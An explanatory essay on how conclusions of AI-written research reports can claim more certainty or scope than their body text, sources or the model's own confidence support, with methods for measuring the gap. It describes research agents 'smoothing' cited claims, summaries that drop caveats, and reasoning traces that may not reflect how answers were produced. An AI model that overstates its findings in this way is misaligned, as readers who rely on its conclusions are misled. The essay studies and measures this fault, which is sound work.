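# Do the Conclusions of AI-Written Reports Claim More Than Their Reasoning Supports?

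## What it means for a conclusion to outrun its support

Large language models, programs trained on vast amounts of text to produce more of it, now write long reports with citations on almost any question. Such a report usually has a body, which sets out findings and their limits, and a conclusion or summary, which may be the only part a hurried reader sees. A conclusion is overstated when it is more certain or broader in scope than its support allows. Human authors also overstate their conclusions, and linguists were studying how researchers strengthen and soften their claims decades before AI could write reports.

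The fault is easiest to see in a small case. This excerpt, invented for the purpose, has three sentences of body text and a summary line:

> Missed appointments fell by about a fifth in the two urban clinics that tried text-message reminders. The reminders probably caused the fall, although both clinics also lengthened their opening hours that spring. Only patients who got the message at least a day ahead missed fewer appointments.
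>
> Summary: Text-message reminders clearly reduce missed appointments.

The summary line drops the limit in each body sentence. It changes "probably" to "clearly", which overstates the certainty. It also widens the scope, because the body describes in the past tense what happened in two urban clinics, while the present-tense "reduce" covers clinics in general. Leaving out the day's notice may do the most harm in practice, since a clinic manager who reads only the summary could schedule the messages for the morning of the appointment and see no benefit.

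The summary also leaves out how much missed appointments fell. This makes the claim vaguer without making it stronger, so it is not an overstatement. Every summary leaves things out, and an omission is a problem only when it makes the claim stronger. A writer can be brief and still avoid this. "In two urban clinics, text-message reminders sent at least a day ahead probably reduced missed appointments" keeps all the limits in sixteen words, compared with the summary's six.

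### Hedges, boosters and the strength of a claim

"Probably" in the excerpt is a hedge, a word or phrase that weakens the writer's commitment to a claim. "May" and "in this sample" are also hedges. The linguist Ken Hyland traces the term to Lakoff (1972). Hyland's *Prudence, Precision, and Politeness* (2005) illustrates it with the difference between "X may cause Y" and "X causes Y". "Clearly" is a booster, a word or phrase that strengthens commitment, and so is "proves". Hyland's *Boosting, hedging and the negotiation of academic knowledge* (1998) treats hedges and boosters as a pair.

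*Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026) distinguishes epistemic certainty (how far evidence supports a claim) from linguistic certainty (how strongly the author words it). A conclusion overstates its certainty when its wording is stronger than the evidence supports. Counting the hedges that vanish between body and summary is not a reliable measure of this, because hedges have several uses. They can report the state of the evidence precisely, but in Hyland's account they also protect the writer from the embarrassment of being wrong and show courtesy to readers who have yet to accept the claim. A summary can therefore sometimes drop a polite "we suggest" without overstating the evidence.

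Decisiveness is how certain a claim sounds to a reader, scored from 0 to 1 from its wording alone. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) defines it as the probability a reader would give to the claim being true after seeing only the response. Each assertion is scored separately, so decisiveness can vary widely from one sentence of a report to the next. A reader might put the excerpt's second sentence at 0.7 and its summary line at 0.95.

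Decisiveness does not measure scope. "Reminders probably reduce missed appointments in every clinic in the world" would score rather low on decisiveness and still go far beyond two clinics. A check for missing hedges alone would pass it. Some scoring schemes therefore treat the two faults separately. *From Tokens to Semantics*, a 2026 paper on detecting false statements in model output, lists dropped qualifiers and over-generalisation as different errors in its instructions for checking summaries.

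Warranted strength is the highest certainty and widest scope that the stated support allows. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument, which *ReportLogic* (Zhao, Huan and colleagues, 2026) uses to judge AI-written reports, helps explain what sets this limit. In this model, an argument has a claim, the grounds for it, a warrant that links the grounds to the claim, and often a qualifier. The grounds in the excerpt are the falls at the two clinics. The warrant is the assumption that reminders, and not longer opening hours, produced them. Because the longer hours could also explain the falls, the warrant is uncertain and the claim needs its qualifier, "probably".

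A conclusion can also be understated, claiming less than its reasoning supports. A writer cannot fix overstatement by adding "may" to every sentence, because the reader then cannot tell the weak claims from the well-supported ones.

### Four kinds of support, and truth

How much a conclusion can claim depends on what counts as its support. The nearest candidate is the body of the report. A reader needs only the report to compare the two, and the excerpt fails this comparison. The same check applies to academic papers. *AI-Facilitated Analysis of Abstracts and Conclusions* (2025) instructs a language model to verify, among many other things, that the answer stated in an abstract adds no claims beyond those in the paper's discussion section.

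The body of a report relies in turn on the sources it cites. If the clinics' own evaluation had described its result as preliminary and the model left that word out of the body, the summary could match the body exactly while both overstated the source. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) uses the term "smoothing" for synthesized claims that are more decisive than the cited documents support.

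Some models also write out a reasoning trace before they answer, and it can contain doubts that the report leaves out. For example, a model might write in its trace that opening hours explain the fall just as well as reminders do. If the report then attributes the fall to reminders without mentioning opening hours, its conclusion claims more than the reasoning supports. However, a trace is imperfect evidence because a model's stated reasoning may not reflect the process that produced its answer. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) raises this point about research agents.

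The last kind of support is the model's intrinsic confidence, an estimate of how sure the model is. Researchers often get it by asking the same question many times and checking whether the answers agree. They can also get it from the probabilities the model assigns to its words or from its internal states. If the model credits the opening hours in half of its reruns on the clinic documents, then a flat "clearly" overstates the model's confidence, whatever the documents show.

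Truth is a fifth standard, independent of the other four. If the fall in missed appointments came only from a change in how the clinics counted them that spring, the careful sixteen-word summary would be false, even though it would still match the body. The original summary line would be true if large trials later established that reminders work in clinics of every kind, however late the message goes out. It would still have overstated the body, because nothing in the report supported so broad a claim.

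A conclusion that agrees with its sources can still be wrong, because the sources may be wrong or misleading. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) examines this danger. A model's confidence can also differ from what the written evidence supports. A model trained on a thousand enthusiastic articles about reminders might give the same answer on every rerun. The word "clearly" in its conclusion would then match its confidence, even if the evidence in the report came from two clinics and was confounded by a change in opening hours.

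### Calibration and faithful calibration

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70% of the claims it makes with 70% confidence are right. That confidence may be intrinsic or verbalized (stated in the model's output as a number or in words). Calibration is a property of a batch of claims, so a model can be calibrated without distinguishing its weak claims from its strong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the example of a score that assigns 60% to every answer when 60% of the answers are right. The score is perfectly calibrated, but a reader can't use it to decide whether to trust one answer over another.

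Faithful calibration is agreement between the decisiveness of a model's wording and its intrinsic confidence, whether or not the claim is true. Yona and colleagues (2024) score each answer separately by the size of the gap between the two. For example, a model asked twenty times for a politician's year of birth might answer 1961 ten times and spread its other ten answers over different years. An unhedged "1961" would then be unfaithful and "possibly 1961" would be faithful, whatever the real year of birth.

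A model can have one property without the other, and *MetaFaith* (2025) scores them separately. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time without hedging is faithful to its own confidence. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and think only more knowledge can fix them. Neither property involves the body of a report, so someone has to read the argument to learn whether the conclusion goes beyond it.

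### How models write and score these texts

An ordinary language model produces text one small piece, or token, at a time, choosing each based on all the text so far. A reasoning model works the same way but writes out its reasoning before its answer. According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's developer documentation, Claude models restate the question, try approaches, check intermediate results and abandon paths that fail, then use this work to write the answer. OpenAI says the reasoning can run from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands. Anthropic shows users either a summary, which a different model writes, or nothing. OpenAI hides the raw reasoning and offers a summary on request, and Google's *Gemini thinking* describes an encrypted record with an optional summary. But most models and providers do return the reasoning, according to *Reasoning Tokens* from OpenRouter, a service that connects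 users to many companies' models. Anyone outside the company who wants to compare a closed model's answer with its reasoning is therefore likely to be working from a summary, which can drop qualifications as a report's conclusion can.

A research agent is a model that searches for and reads documents, then writes a report with citations. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) describes a loop that such systems increasingly share: plan, retrieve, read, update, synthesize. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) describes the agent's tools as a web search, which returns titles, addresses and short snippets, and a fetch command, which returns the content of a page. The agent uses both repeatedly to gather evidence, then writes the report from it. Some systems add intermediate steps. In *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026), reader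 agents extract passages, an aggregator condenses them into mini-reports, and a writer agent turns those into the final text. The system in *Nomad* (2026) generates a report's summary from the outline and central thread instead of the raw evidence, though the summary must name the most important qualification. A caveat deep inside a source can be lost at any of these steps, so the model that writes the summary may never see it.

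A model judge is a language model that scores text against written instructions describing the faults to look for. Researchers often also give it something to compare the text with, and it usually gives reasons for its verdict. The judge in *From Tokens to Semantics*, for example, receives a financial text, a list of key facts from it and a summary, and returns a yes-or-no flag, a severity rating and an explanation for each claim. Judges make it practical to check thousands of long reports. However, Zhao and colleagues list several known biases, including sensitivity to length, to the order of the answers and to whether the judge wrote the text itself. Researchers therefore need to check a judge's scores against those of people who did the same task.

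A reward model also scores text, but it learns its standards from choices rather than from written instructions. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, record which one people (or another model) preferred, and train the reward model to score the preferred answer higher. They then use its scores to train a second model, which shifts towards whatever scores well. If the people who made the choices tended to prefer firm closing lines, the reward model would learn to score firmness highly, whether or not the rest of the answer supported it.

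### Which comparisons researchers have made

Researchers have studied some of these comparisons more than others. Many studies test reports against their cited sources. Some check single citations, while Singha Roy and colleagues examine conclusions that draw on many documents at once. Researchers have also developed definitions and metrics for how well wording matches intrinsic confidence, and have tested how far reasoning traces can be trusted as accounts of the answers that follow them. Standard benchmarks exist for testing whether answers are true, at least for short questions with known answers.

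Researchers have hardly measured how a report's conclusion compares with its own body, although this requires only the report itself. *ReportLogic* comes nearest. Zhao and colleagues ask which of two reports has the better internal logic, and one of their eight criteria is whether the conclusions are properly scoped. However, a preference between two reports does not measure how far either conclusion exceeds the text above it. Thelwall compares how strongly the abstract, discussion and conclusion of the same document state its main result, but the documents are published journal articles, not the output of research agents.

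Findings about how accurately a report represents its cited sources cannot show whether its conclusion claims more than its reasoning supports. An agent may overstate its sources in the body and then summarize the body accurately, or it may represent its sources carefully and then overstate the conclusion.

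## Judging how strongly a claim is worded

To tell whether a conclusion claims more than its reasoning supports, researchers first need to measure how strongly it is worded. They count hedges and boosters from a word list, have a model judge score its decisiveness, or ask people what probability a phrase conveys to them. Human readings are slow and expensive to collect, but the other two methods are judged against them because decisiveness is defined by how readers interpret the words.

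### Counting words from a list

A program can score a text by counting the words that appear on a list and adjusting for the text's length. This costs almost nothing to run, and anyone can check which words produced the score. *When Certainty Is an Artifact* (Chen, 2026) tried this on 85 interviews with four public commentators, including the investor Ray Dalio. The certainty words included "absolutely", "clearly", "never" and "everyone", and the hedges included "maybe", "likely" and "seems". Chen then had a language model label each of the 32,625 sentences as emphatic, hedged or neutral.

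The list marked 547 of Dalio's sentences as highly certain. The model rated 223 of them (41%) differently, including 135 that it rated as hedged. In one, Dalio mentions bets that are "not the certain bets" and admits to being "never absolutely totally confident". He is expressing doubt, but the list counts "certain", "never" and "absolutely" as three marks of certainty. It also counts "certain" in "a certain body", where the word only means "particular", and it ignores qualifiers, so "sort of clear" counts as "clear" and "almost everything" as "everything".

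The error is harder to fix in a 202-word sentence that opens "I think for everyone and for me". The sentence tells a personal story about learning from painful mistakes, and "I think" marks all of it as opinion. Chen's list includes "everyone" but not "I think", so it misses the hedge. Adding "I think", which appears four times, would help, but each use would still count as a single hedge even though it qualifies the whole sentence.

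Research reports contain a lot of similarly misleading wording. For example, "It is by no means clear that the reminders caused the fall" would earn a point for certainty because it contains the word "clear", even though the sentence expresses doubt.

Chen also reports that months with more negative vocabulary had more certainty words, with correlations from 0.72 to 0.93, and that the link mostly disappeared once the model did the labelling. Two standard word lists, one of them Hyland's, gave the same strong correlations as Chen's own. These correlations deserve less weight than the examples because Chen's formula, as printed, divides a month's total matches by the average length of one interview. A month with five interviews therefore scores about five times as high as a month with one, for every kind of word. That alone would make all the categories rise and fall together, whichever list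 supplied the words. Hedging words did track negative words about as closely as certainty words did. The 41% is also limited evidence, since no person rated the sentences.

A language model can find the hedges more reliably. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) used one to extract the hedge from each sentence and checked 300 samples by hand. The model missed no hedges, and 97% of what it extracted was correct. However, the sentences were written by models told to use at most one hedge per sentence, and most prose is less regular. Finding "probably" in a sentence also doesn't establish how strong the sentence sounds.

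### Asking a model judge

Yona and colleagues ask the judge for a number because a yes-or-no label would put "almost certain" and "about even" in the same group. But a score of 0.7 has no clear meaning until the scale is defined. Researchers usually define it with few-shot anchoring. They put several statements in the prompt with scores that come from human ratings, then ask the judge to score a new statement in the same way.

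*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) includes such a prompt in full. Among its eleven anchors, a statement that someone "was probably born in Épinal" scores 0.689, one with odds "about even" scores 0.506, and the bare "The answer is 100" scores 1.0. A claim can therefore get the top score without any boosters. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) gives the judge the average and spread of human ratings for each phrase, and tells it to ignore anything it knows about the subject. Without that instruction, a judge that knows a claim is false might give it a lower score, even though being false doesn't change how sure the claim sounds.

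Gani and colleagues compared scores from one judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with human ratings. The Pearson correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together, was 0.884 on 300 short answers and 0.629 on 759 longer texts. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error (root mean squared error) was about 0.14 on the short answers and 0.19 on the longer texts. A cheaper model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, reached a correlation of 0.827 on the short answers when it scored twenty per request but only 0.436 when it scored them one at a time, so a judge that passes a check in one set-up may fail in another.

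The short-answer figure probably overstates how well the judge performs. The researchers made the 300 sentences by inserting phrases from a survey of probability words into factual answers. They used the survey's value for each phrase as the sentence's correct score, and nobody rated the sentences themselves. One anchor says "There's little chance that anyone other than" a certain Peruvian novelist directed a certain film. Its score of 0.129 fits "little chance", but the sentence means that the novelist almost certainly did direct the film. The word lists have the same problem with negation, and a judge that learns from this anchor could agree with the answer key while disagreeing with readers.

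The scales also differ in how they score refusals. Under Gani and colleagues' rules, "not enough information" scores 1.0. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) told their human raters to give a refusal 0. The same honest sentence can therefore score at either end of the scale. Reports quite often conclude that the evidence is not enough to settle a question, so anyone who scores them has to choose a rule beforehand.

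Tao and colleagues also measured the error of several scorers on short hedged answers, using a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-5 was off by about 17 points with Yona and colleagues' decisiveness prompt and by about 14 with a simpler prompt. A small model trained on human ratings was off by about 7 and cost almost nothing to run. However, the researchers kept only 12,762 of the 50,000 ratings they had collected, choosing those close to the ratings of workers who had followed the instructions carefully. This filter removed much of the ordinary disagreement between people before the test, and the small model was trained on ratings that had passed the same filter.

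Judges are more reliable when they only have to rank phrases by how certain they sound. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025), a Llama 4 model consistently scored "almost certain" above "unlikely" and "probably not".

### Asking people what a phrase conveys

The survey behind many of these anchors asked more than 120 people about 18 phrases. In the values that Gani and colleagues reproduce, "almost certain" is 0.92, "highly likely" 0.87, "likely" 0.71, "probably" 0.69, "about even" 0.51 and "unlikely" 0.21. Tao and colleagues object that such a short list covers little of what people write. Research reports rely on "suggests" and "is consistent with", for example, but Gani and colleagues give no value for either. A phrase's score can also depend on its context. One of the anchors, a sentence about evolution from another dataset, contains "likely"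 but has a score of only 0.267.

People also disagree about how certain a sentence sounds. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, showed 129 people pairs of sentences and asked which expressed more certainty. Agreement was about 0.25 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. So a single reader's judgment, however careful, partly reflects how that reader interprets the wording.

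The longer texts in Gani and colleagues' test came from *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues, 2024), in which 14 coders rated 800 texts, including newspaper comments, persuasive arguments and scientific prose. An individual coder's scores correlated at about 0.7 with the average, so the judge's 0.629 on long texts looks respectable. Much of the gap between short and long texts may arise because a long passage can contain both strongly worded and cautiously worded claims, which a single score has to cover.

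Ghafouri and colleagues also trained a scorer and compared its scores with ratings from 467 Americans. The overall Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, was 0.59. But the texts included originals and versions that a model had rewritten to sound more or less assertive. The correlation was only 0.05 within the less assertive versions, and about 0.4 within both the originals and the more assertive versions. The scorer was good at detecting a deliberate change of tone but much worse at ranking texts with a similar tone. This weakness matters for judging reports because a report's body and conclusion usually have a similar tone.

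Model judges agree with people more closely when their scores are averaged over many texts. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), model judges and people rated the same 300 texts for traits such as guardedness and deference. Their scores for single texts correlated at between 0.14 and 0.60, depending on the trait, but their average scores for each of the 25 models agreed substantially better. A judge can therefore be useful for comparing two research agents over hundreds of reports even if it is unreliable on a single sentence.

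### Hedges that name no condition

A hedge can lower a claim's score without giving the reader any information. *Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) addresses this problem with a framework that covers rhetorical devices, markers of certainty and doubt, and the way a whole argument ends. It separates genuine markers, which tie a claim to evidence or give it a definite degree of likelihood, from performed ones, which only sound humble. "Judging by the biopsy results, the tumour may respond" is genuine. "It depends on how one defines causation" is performed, because it doesn't include a definition or say what would change under it. In a report on appointment reminders, "the relationship between reminders and attendance is complex" would also be performed. It would be more useful to write that "both clinics also lengthened their opening hours", which gives the reader another possible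 cause to weigh.

Bakhshi compared 75 essays by human experts, 75 by non-experts and 75 by four language models. About one in nine sentences in the models' essays had a performed hedge, compared with about one in 17 in both human groups' essays. Genuine markers were most common in the experts' essays (0.283 per sentence), followed by the models' (0.242) and the non-experts' (0.182).

The framework then combines these rates. If *g* is the number of genuine markers per sentence, *p* the number of performed ones and *r* the number of rhetorical devices, its two main scores are

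divergence = *r* × *p* / (*g* + 1)

genuine-to-performed ratio = *g* / (*p* + 1)

Divergence is high when a text is both ornate and full of empty hedges. It averaged 0.017 in the models' essays and 0.009 in the experts'. The ratio is harder to defend because the 1 added to its denominator outweighs the small rates. Bakhshi reads a value above 1 as a sign that genuine markers outnumber performed ones, but experts scored only 0.27 while using about five genuine markers for each performed one. Dividing the group averages directly gives about 5 for experts, 3 for non-experts and 2 for models. This puts the models' essays below the non-experts', whereas Bakhshi's ratio puts them above.

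A more basic reason not to use these scores to detect overstatement is that Bakhshi counts adverbs at every level of certainty as genuine markers, including "certainly" and "clearly". A summary that changed "probably" to "clearly" would keep its score. The third level comes closer to detecting overstatement. It uses the label "premature closure" for endings that assert an answer before the argument has justified it, as in "While these questions are admittedly complex, it is clear that". The models' essays did not differ significantly from the human ones in premature closure, but they were more likely to end in open uncertainty, at 24% compared with 8% for non-experts and under 3% for experts.

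That last difference may come from the prompt, which told the models to engage honestly with uncertainty. The essays were all in English, and a language model did the labelling, which was not checked against human coders. The distinction between genuine and performed hedges is still useful when reading a conclusion, because readers can ignore a performed hedge without losing any information.

### Certainty and scope need separate questions

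A certainty score does not measure scope, so a reader might give 0.95 to both "the drug works" and "the drug worked in this trial".

Word lists further blur the difference between how certain a claim is and how much it covers. Chen's list counts "always", "everyone" and "everything" as markers of certainty, although they describe a claim's scope. "Everyone in the trial may have improved by chance" covers every participant but is worded tentatively. Bakhshi's genuine markers include phrases that restrict a claim, such as "according to" and "judging by", but the score counts them together with words like "may" and "probably".

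Judging a claim's strength by its certainty alone can also produce false alarms. Suppose the body of a report says "the drug probably works in adults" and the conclusion says "the drug worked in this trial". The conclusion is more certain but claims less, because it covers only what the researchers observed.

A checker can assess scope without a numerical score by listing whom each claim covers, where and when, under what conditions and compared with what, and then noting which of these details the conclusion has dropped or widened. A present-tense statement such as "reminders reduce missed appointments" specifies almost none of them, and readers supply their own. The judges' agreement figures concern certainty or assertiveness, so they don't show that a model can compare scope well.

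### How readers act on the wording

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, tested whether the wording of an AI's answer affects whether people rely on it. They recruited 45 bilingual speakers for each of three languages besides English, and gave them hard geography questions with only the opening of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's...". Participants chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. They relied on answers with emphatic openings 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese.

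Participants were also more willing to rely on hedged answers in Japanese than in English. The researchers think readers discount hedges in Japanese because its speakers routinely hedge more. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, did hedge more in Japanese, but the discounting cancelled out the effect on reliance. A decisiveness scale based on English ratings would therefore make Japanese conclusions look more cautious than Japanese readers find them.

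Rathi and colleagues cite earlier work in which people relied more on plain answers, with no marker of certainty, than on emphatic ones. This fits the judges' habit of giving plain statements the top score. A conclusion can still sound completely certain after words like "clearly" are removed.

Whether a hedge helps depends on which claim it qualifies. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, showed 210 people recordings of a puzzle in which an AI chose pieces from a human's descriptions. When participants saw the AI's usual messages but not the board, they accepted 78% of its wrong moves and did no better than chance at telling correct moves from wrong ones. When the researchers added a precise description of the chosen piece and hedged the moves they knew to be wrong, participants accepted 36% of the wrong moves and 74% of the correct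 ones.

No real system can reliably identify which of its moves are wrong. When the researchers placed hedges according to the model's own uncertainty, which flagged errors only slightly better than chance, participants deferred to the hedges but made no better decisions. Poelitz and colleagues also describe an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which phrases such as "I'm not sure" made people accept fewer answers but did not make them more accurate. The number of hedges in a report is therefore a poor guide to whether it will mislead readers, and which claims are hedged matters more. Neither the trivia task nor the puzzle involved a long report, where readers may forget an early hedge before they reach the conclusion.

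### Choosing a method for a long report

Comparing claims in pairs works best for most checks of a long report. A checker splits the conclusion into single claims, finds the sentence in the supporting text that makes the same claim as each one, and asks a model judge which version sounds more certain. This avoids giving one score to a long, mixed passage, where judges do worst. A word list is still useful for finding sentences to check.

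Belem and colleagues' procedure is a good one to follow. They give the judge the two sentences as "Text A" and "Text B", without identifying the original. The judge picks one of five options, from "clearly A" to "clearly B", then repeats the comparison with the order reversed. They count the pair as a tie if the two verdicts favor different texts, and use the milder verdict if the two differ only in strength. On 240 pairs, the judge's verdicts had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the human consensus, compared with 0.34 for the average annotator. Older trained scorers, which rate each text separately, gave nearly every text a high score, which made it hard to distinguish moderate certainty from strong.

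When the two sentences are scored separately, the difference between the scores contains the error from both. With a typical error of 0.14 per sentence, the error on the difference is about 0.2 if the two errors are independent. For longer passages it is nearer 0.27. It would be smaller if the judge misread both texts in the same direction. Changing "probably" to "clearly" might raise a sentence's score from 0.7 to 0.95, so even a blatant overstatement would be hard to distinguish from scoring error. Separate scores work better for averages over many reports, where random errors shrink, although a consistent bias in the judge will not.

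The error in a pairwise verdict can't be measured in points, and with a correlation of 0.47, the verdict on any one pair could easily be wrong. Belem and colleagues validated the method only for pairs that express the same claim, and tested it on single sentences that a model had rewritten. Anyone who uses it on reports should have several people judge a sample of the pairs, because one reader's judgment poorly predicts other readers'. Until then, a verdict of "clearly" in both orders is reasonable evidence that the certainty has changed, and a verdict of "slightly" is a reason to read the passage. Scope needs a separate question for each pair, and no error rate has been published for that question.

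## Comparing a report's conclusions with its own body text

A reader with only the report can still check whether its conclusions claim more than the body text supports. A conclusion usually draws on several passages, so it can justifiably be more certain than any one of them, and sometimes it should be less certain than all of them. The reader therefore has to work out how strong a claim the passages together support before looking at the conclusion's wording, rather than only counting the hedges it dropped.

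### Working out what the body supports

Suppose the body of a report gives three findings in favor of a claim, and each finding is three times as likely to turn up if the claim is true as if it is false. A reader who begins at even odds multiplies by three for each finding:

1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27

Odds of 27 to 1 are a probability of 27/28, or 96%. One finding alone would give odds of 3 to 1, or 75%. An author could therefore write "probably" after each finding and "almost certainly" in the conclusion without overstating.

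Multiplying is valid only if the findings are independent, meaning that someone who already knew whether the claim was true would learn nothing about one finding from another. If a ministry, a newspaper and a trade association all quote the same survey, the report has one finding, and the odds stay at 3 to 1. Findings that partly overlap usually put the claim's probability between 75% and 96%. Research agents easily run into this problem because a web search can return five pages that repeat one press release, and each page gets its own citation.

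The starting odds matter too. If a claim seemed only 10% likely beforehand (odds of 1 to 9), the same three independent findings raise its odds to 27 to 9, or 3 to 1 again. Authors seldom say how plausible a claim was before the evidence, so the checker has to pick a starting point and state it.

A conclusion that depends on several steps can be much less likely than any one of them. For example, text-message reminders will save a clinic money only if the messages reach patients, the patients read them, more patients turn up, the clinic has staff free to see them, and the extra visits bring in more than the messages cost. If each step is 90% likely and the steps are independent, the probability that all five hold is 0.9⁵, or 59%. The report's body can therefore be right to call each step "very likely", but using the same words for the conclusion would greatly overstate its probability.

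That figure depends heavily on how the steps are related. Each step has a 10% chance of failing. If no two steps fail together, the chances of failure add up to 50%, so the argument holds half the time. If the steps only fail together, it holds 90% of the time. Without knowing how the steps are related, a checker can say only that the probability that the argument holds is between 50% and 90%. If a step failed, the clinic might still save money for some other reason, but the report hasn't given one.

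A search for missing hedges would not catch this sort of overstatement, because the conclusion is worded as confidently as the sentences it came from. Few reports contain numbers that a checker could multiply, so the arithmetic is mostly useful for deciding what to ask, such as whether the supporting passages rely on the same source and whether the conclusion needs all of them to be right or just one.

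### Rules that tie wording to evidence

Medical reviewers and intelligence analysts both have lists of approved wording. Medical reviewers use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) to rate the certainty of a body of evidence at one of four levels, each with its own wording. They write that a treatment "reduces" deaths when certainty is high, "probably reduces" them when it is moderate, and "may reduce" them when it is low. At the lowest level, they write that the evidence is very uncertain. Evidence from randomized trials starts at high and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for problems such as bias, inconsistent results or small samples.

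It is safer to compare a report's conclusions with the evidence its body describes than with the body's hedges, which can themselves be too strong. In the invented clinics, missed appointments fell after reminders and longer opening hours were introduced in the same spring. Under GRADE, a before-and-after comparison in two clinics starts at low certainty, so a reviewer would write that reminders "may reduce" missed appointments. The body text said "probably", which is already one level too high.

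US intelligence analysts work from a table of probabilities. ODNI's *ICD 203*, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, gives them two sets of terms for seven ranges and strongly encourages them not to mix the sets:

| First set | Second set | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
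| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

By this table, three findings at 3 to 1 justify "almost certain" if they are independent, but only "likely" if they come from one source. The conclusion of the five-step argument could be anything from "roughly even chance" to "very likely".

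The directive's ranges differ somewhat from how ordinary readers interpret the same phrases. In the survey behind many of the judges' scoring anchors, respondents put "almost certain" at 92%, below the directive's floor of 95%, and "unlikely" at 21%, near the bottom of a range that runs up to 45%. A checker who scored the conclusion on one scale and the body on the other would find gaps that don't exist.

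The directive distinguishes likelihood from confidence and bars analysts from putting both in the same sentence. Senior officials had found such sentences confusing. Likelihood is the chance that something is so, and confidence is how well supported the estimate of that chance is. An analyst can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and can have low confidence in calling an event "likely" if the only source is one doubtful informant. In the official guidance that the National Intelligence University reviewed, confidence depends mainly on the quality of the sourcing. In some of it, confidence also depends on the assumptions involved, the difficulty of the question and the chance that someone is deceiving the analyst.

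Analysts were looking for a better way to express uncertainty long before the directive. In January 1976, the Defense Intelligence Agency tried using percentages in two of its major product lines, according to *ICs Struggle to Express*, an article on the CIA's website. The current rules, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015, since amended), require agency heads to ensure that analysts are trained in them every year.

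Most reports by language models don't distinguish how likely a claim is from how good the evidence for it is, and a conclusion can overstate the evidence while giving the same likelihood as the body. If the body says that a merger is "likely, though this rests on a single unnamed source" and the summary says only that it is "likely", the summary leaves out the reason to doubt it. GRADE's wording would show this difference, because "may" and "probably" describe how good the evidence is, but a decisiveness score might not.

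### The 2002 Iraq estimate and its public version

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies produced a classified National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons programs, and the CIA issued an unclassified white paper on the same subject. The Senate Intelligence Committee later compared the two and found, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*, that the public version left out important dissenting opinions and overstated what the United States knew about Iraq's alleged stockpiles. In one place, it also contained threatening language that was not in the classified text.

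An article reposted by the Global Policy Forum lists some of the changes. The estimate read, "We assess that Baghdad has begun renewed production of mustard, sarin, cyclosarin, and VX". The white paper dropped the first three words and kept the rest as a plain statement. It also dropped the admission that "we have little specific information on Iraq's CW [chemical weapons] stockpile". The committee concluded that removing the caveats had misrepresented the agencies' judgments to the public, who could not read the classified version.

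"We assess" is a fairly weak hedge. It marks the sentence as an inference, but many readers would still take the claim as nearly certain, and a judge comparing the two versions might find only a small difference. The missing admission about the stockpile matters more, but the white paper has no matching sentence to compare it with, so a checker has to gather everything in the fuller text that bears on a claim, including passages the shorter text ignores.

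The estimate was not a reliable standard either, because the same committee concluded that most of the estimate's key judgments went beyond the underlying intelligence or lacked support in it. A white paper that kept every caveat would have matched the estimate but still overstated the intelligence.

The caveats also may not have been lost in summarizing. Prados, in *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings*, points to a draft of the white paper from July 2002, before the estimate existed. Congress did not insist on an estimate until September. If officials had largely settled the public text before the estimate was written, it was not a summary in the ordinary sense. The same could happen in a model's report, since some systems write the summary from an outline instead of the finished text. Comparing two texts can show that they disagree, but finding out why takes other evidence.

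### A protocol for measuring the gap

When a conclusion restates a single sentence from the body, comparing the two as a pair is the most reliable test. Many conclusions have no single counterpart, and for those a checker can score the conclusion and its support separately:

1. Split the conclusion and any summary into single claims. For each one, write a neutral version that keeps the full scope and removes words like "clearly" and "may".
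2. Search the whole body for passages that bear on the claim, including limitations and contrary evidence. Leave out passages that merely repeat the conclusion, or it will end up supporting itself.
3. Have one judge score the decisiveness of the original conclusion, from 0 to 1, without seeing the body.
4. Give a second judge the neutral claim and the passages, but not the conclusion, and ask for the highest probability that the passages support. The judge should note which passages share a source and which steps the claim depends on.
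5. Subtract the second score from the first. A positive gap is an overstatement and a negative gap an understatement.

The two judges can be the same model in separate sessions. If one judge sees both texts, a confident conclusion may bias its reading of the evidence, or the judge may be biased toward scoring conclusions as overstated. Singha Roy and colleagues' SmoothScore measures a similar gap against cited documents.

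If the neutral claim keeps the conclusion's full scope, the protocol can detect a conclusion that is too broad. For example, if the body covers two clinics and the claim covers all clinics, the passages support the claim less well and the second score falls. The checker should still record what the conclusion overstated, because the score does not show whether it was the certainty or the scope.

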